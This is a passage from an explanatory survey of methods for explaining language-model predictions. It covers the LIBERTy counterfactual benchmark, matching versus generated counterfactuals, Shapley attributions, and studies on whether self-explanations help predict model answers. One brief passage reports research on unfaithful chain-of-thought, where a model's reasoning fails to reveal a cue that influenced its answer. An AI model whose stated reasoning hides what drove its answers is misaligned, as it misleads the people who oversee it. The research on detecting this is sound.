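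CEBaB covers only four concepts, and its reference texts depend on how people chose to edit. Toker and colleagues built a benchmark, also called LIBERTy, in which a simulation determines what else should change. They create each pair as follows:

1. They write equations that calculate each concept, such as a person's age or job experience, from its causes plus a random amount.
2. They draw values for all the concepts, along with a persona (a few personal facts) and a template for the structure of the text.
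3. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a text from these ingredients at a temperature of zero.
4. To create the counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the random amounts, persona and template, and recalculate everything that depends on the changed concept.
5. GPT-4o writes a new text from the new values.

One data set about nurses divides age and years of experience into three bands each, numbered 0 to 2. Its equations calculate the experience band by multiplying the age band by 0.8, adding a random amount, and rounding the result. If the random amount is 0.1, a nurse aged 34 to 44 (band 1) gets 0.9, which rounds to band 1, or 10 to 19 years of experience. Moving the nurse to the 46-to-55 age band (band 2) gives 1.7, which rounds to band 2, or 20 to 25 years. The second text then describes an older nurse with a longer career, and the nurse's license and seniority may change too.

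A temperature of zero avoids the random differences in wording that sampling would add to each pair. The personas and templates provide variety instead. The texts average more than 300 words.

| Data set | Simulated text | What the model predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with human resources | Whether the nurse experiences no, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
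| Disease detection | A forum post about symptoms | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's personal statement | The applicant's quality, from weak to outstanding | 998 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on the simulated data, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training.

They scored the explanations in two ways. The error is the average distance between the estimated and actual effects, so a perfect estimate scores 0. The second score, order-faithfulness, uses a condition that Gat and colleagues proposed, which is that if a method ranks one concept above another, the first should have the larger true effect. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons that meet this condition, so guessing would score about 0.5. Suppose changing an applicant's gender raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.05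 and changing their education raises it by 0.20. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.90 are far too high but in the right order, while estimates of 0.13 and 0.12 are much closer but in the wrong order.

| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts that already have the new value, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
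| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted probabilities for the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts whose other predicted concepts are the same | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds similar texts using general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds similar texts using a model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
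| LEACE (disease data only) | Erases the concept from the model's internal representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ConceptSHAP | Gives each concept a Shapley value for the whole data set | global only | global only |

The best matching method, FT Match, put about three quarters of the comparisons in the right order, while generated counterfactuals did no better than guessing. However, the set-up somewhat favored FT Match because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as three of the explained models. Its order-faithfulness was 0.88 for explanations of DeBERTa but 0.70 for those of GPT-4o.

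ConceptSHAP scores concepts rather than words. Toker and colleagues published its top three concepts for two combinations of model and data set, and each list included only one of the three concepts with the largest actual effects. For the Qwen model and the nurse data, the three with the largest effects were gender, department and age, but ConceptSHAP's top three were gender, race and seniority. Three concepts picked at random from the seven would include 1.3 of the correct ones on average. FT Match's top three included two of the correct concepts for this combination and all three for the other.

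Two lists are too few to judge how good ConceptSHAP is. ConceptSHAP measures how much each concept contributes to the model's predictive performance, not the effect of changing the concept, and it requires access to the model's internals. The result is a reason not to read its rankings as causal effects, but it doesn't test Shapley values for the words or sentences of a prompt.

### Why LIBERTy reverses CEBaB's ranking

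Generated counterfactuals had beaten every matching method in Gat and colleagues' earlier experiment, which used CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. CEBaB's human editors changed as little of each review as they could, and a language model asked for an edit does much the same, so generated counterfactuals score well partly because they resemble human edits. In LIBERTy, the reference text also includes the knock-on changes that the equations produce. Matching methods choose from texts produced by the same equations, which already contain typical knock-on changes, while a model that edits a text without having seen the data has to guess them.

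Letting Gemini guess which concepts depend on the target may have made the explanations less faithful. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data with the three trained models. Telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an order-faithfulness of 0.58. Allowing it to change concepts that depend on the target gave 0.54, yet they described this prompt as the best and used it in the main experiment. The choice may have lowered the score for generated counterfactuals by a few hundredths, but not enough to explain the gap with matching.

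The two benchmarks therefore favor different methods partly because they measure different effects. CEBaB comes closer to measuring the direct effect of editing one thing, while LIBERTy measures the total effect in a simulated world. An employer who wants to know how a model responds when "she" becomes "he" can make that edit and run the model. LIBERTy's results don't undermine that test, but they are evidence against assuming that an edit written by a language model shows what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed.

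An obvious objection to LIBERTy is that both the texts and the causal equations are artificial. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation has to match the model, not the world, so the equations needn't be true of real nurses or applicants. This is a good answer for the equations. To check the texts, they had 13 people read samples. The readers found 94.2 percent of the intended concept values and rated pairs of texts 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly one was a counterfactual of the other.

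The CV data did worse, with only 84.7 percent of the values present. If a text omits a concept, the measured effect of changing that concept will be misleading. GPT-4o also rewrites the whole text, so other wording can change. In one published pair, a male nurse called James became an unnamed woman who works in intensive care instead of psychiatry and opens the interview with different small talk. The move to intensive care follows from the equations, but the missing name and the small talk do not, and the model being explained may have responded to them. LIBERTy is strong evidence about how methods compare on this kind of text, but a method that does well on it still needs to be checked on the user's own documents.

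### Predicting what the model will do next

People often want an explanation so that they can predict what a model will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help with this. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers. Generality is higher when the explanation lets the reader infer answers to a more varied set of questions.

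In one example, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. From this explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

On yes/no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 percent and GPT-3.5's about 77 percent. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was (0.012), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting the models' behavior.

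A precision of 80 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would do with only the model's original answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) includes this comparison. In the study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, with and without its explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

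Language models predicted better with the same kind of explanation, and they gained more from it than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people had also answered, the predicting model agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time. Testing one model's explanation on another model costs little, but it can't replace testing it on people if people will rely on it.

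The most positive evidence for self-explanations comes from the study of 18 models by Mayne and colleagues. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. That share averaged 43 percent on diabetes cases but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. The altered cases were real rows from seven data sets that differed from the original in at most two features, so they avoided the contradictions that artificial edits can introduce.

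Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of why the gains were not larger. For Qwen3 32B, even a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would have gained 78 percent, but the actual gain was 36 percent. Much of the gain came from information that was not specific to the explained model. Three GPT-5 models' explanations of their own answers gave a gain of 35.9 percent, and explanations of the same answers by models from other families gave 31.7 percent, nearly nine tenths as much.

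Attributions can be tested the same way once they are put into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used MExGen, which alters parts of the input and scores their influence, to explain how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

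| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| Top-scored sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| Top-scored sentence and its top words | 8.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 2.1 |
| Top-scored word | −0.3 |

A single word helped no more than no explanation, which is another reason to choose larger units for long texts. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the gain to 16.9 points. The fluent version did much worse than the plain template, so a developer who rewrites attributions for fluency should check that the rewrite keeps the evidence.

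The written reasoning did best, but again much of the benefit extended to other models' answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. The test also covers only questions whose answers are in a supplied passage.

Developers can train models to do well on this kind of test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered prompts. Some prompts contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the other model had to predict what the first would answer without it. Training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points, but raised accuracy on more varied altered questions by only 2. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer.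 A high score therefore applies to the kind of change tested, so the test should include the changes users expect to meet.

### What to report with a Shapley explanation

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist also covers methods based on gradients and on passing scores back through a network. For a Shapley explanation of a prompt, six items are enough for a reader to interpret the numbers and repeat the calculation. The examples come from Mohammadi's study of the flight question.

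| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The units and how many there are | 49 words, prices, times and other pieces |
| Reference | What the input looks like with no features present | A prompt of underscores |
| Removal rule | What happens to a feature when it is absent | An underscore replaces it |
| Scale | The output and its units | Log-odds of "A" over "B" |
| Sampling error | The number of samples and the uncertainty | 1,000 orders; 95 percent interval of 9.8 to 12.4 percent for the share of the prices and times |
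| Leave-one-out effects | The effect of removing each important feature from the full input | 1.88 for "$200", which has a Shapley value of 0.19 |

Without the last row, readers might conclude that the price hardly mattered. The analyst should also report the exact model version and temperature, because a company can change the model behind an interface.

A counterfactual explanation needs to include the distance measure, the features the search could change, the number of starting points it used, and how often the model gives the stated output for the final edited input.

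### When a direct edit is enough

Many users don't need an attribution. Someone who wants to know whether a higher price would change a model's choice can raise the price and run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The same kind of test can check a cause named in a model's own explanation, or the effect of a sensitive feature that worries a regulator.

Researchers can also use pairs of complete texts to answer broader questions. Toker and colleagues used theirs to measure, without any explanation method, how strongly each model responded to a nurse's age and everything that followed from it. The absolute changes in the three outcome probabilities summed to an average of 1.05 for the trained Qwen model and 0.30 for GPT-4o, out of a possible 2.

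Attributions are more useful when the prompt is long and the user doesn't know which part to suspect. A Shapley calculation or a sparse surrogate can narrow a hundred sentences to a few candidates, including any that make each other redundant. The user can then edit those sentences, separately and together, and see whether the answer changes.
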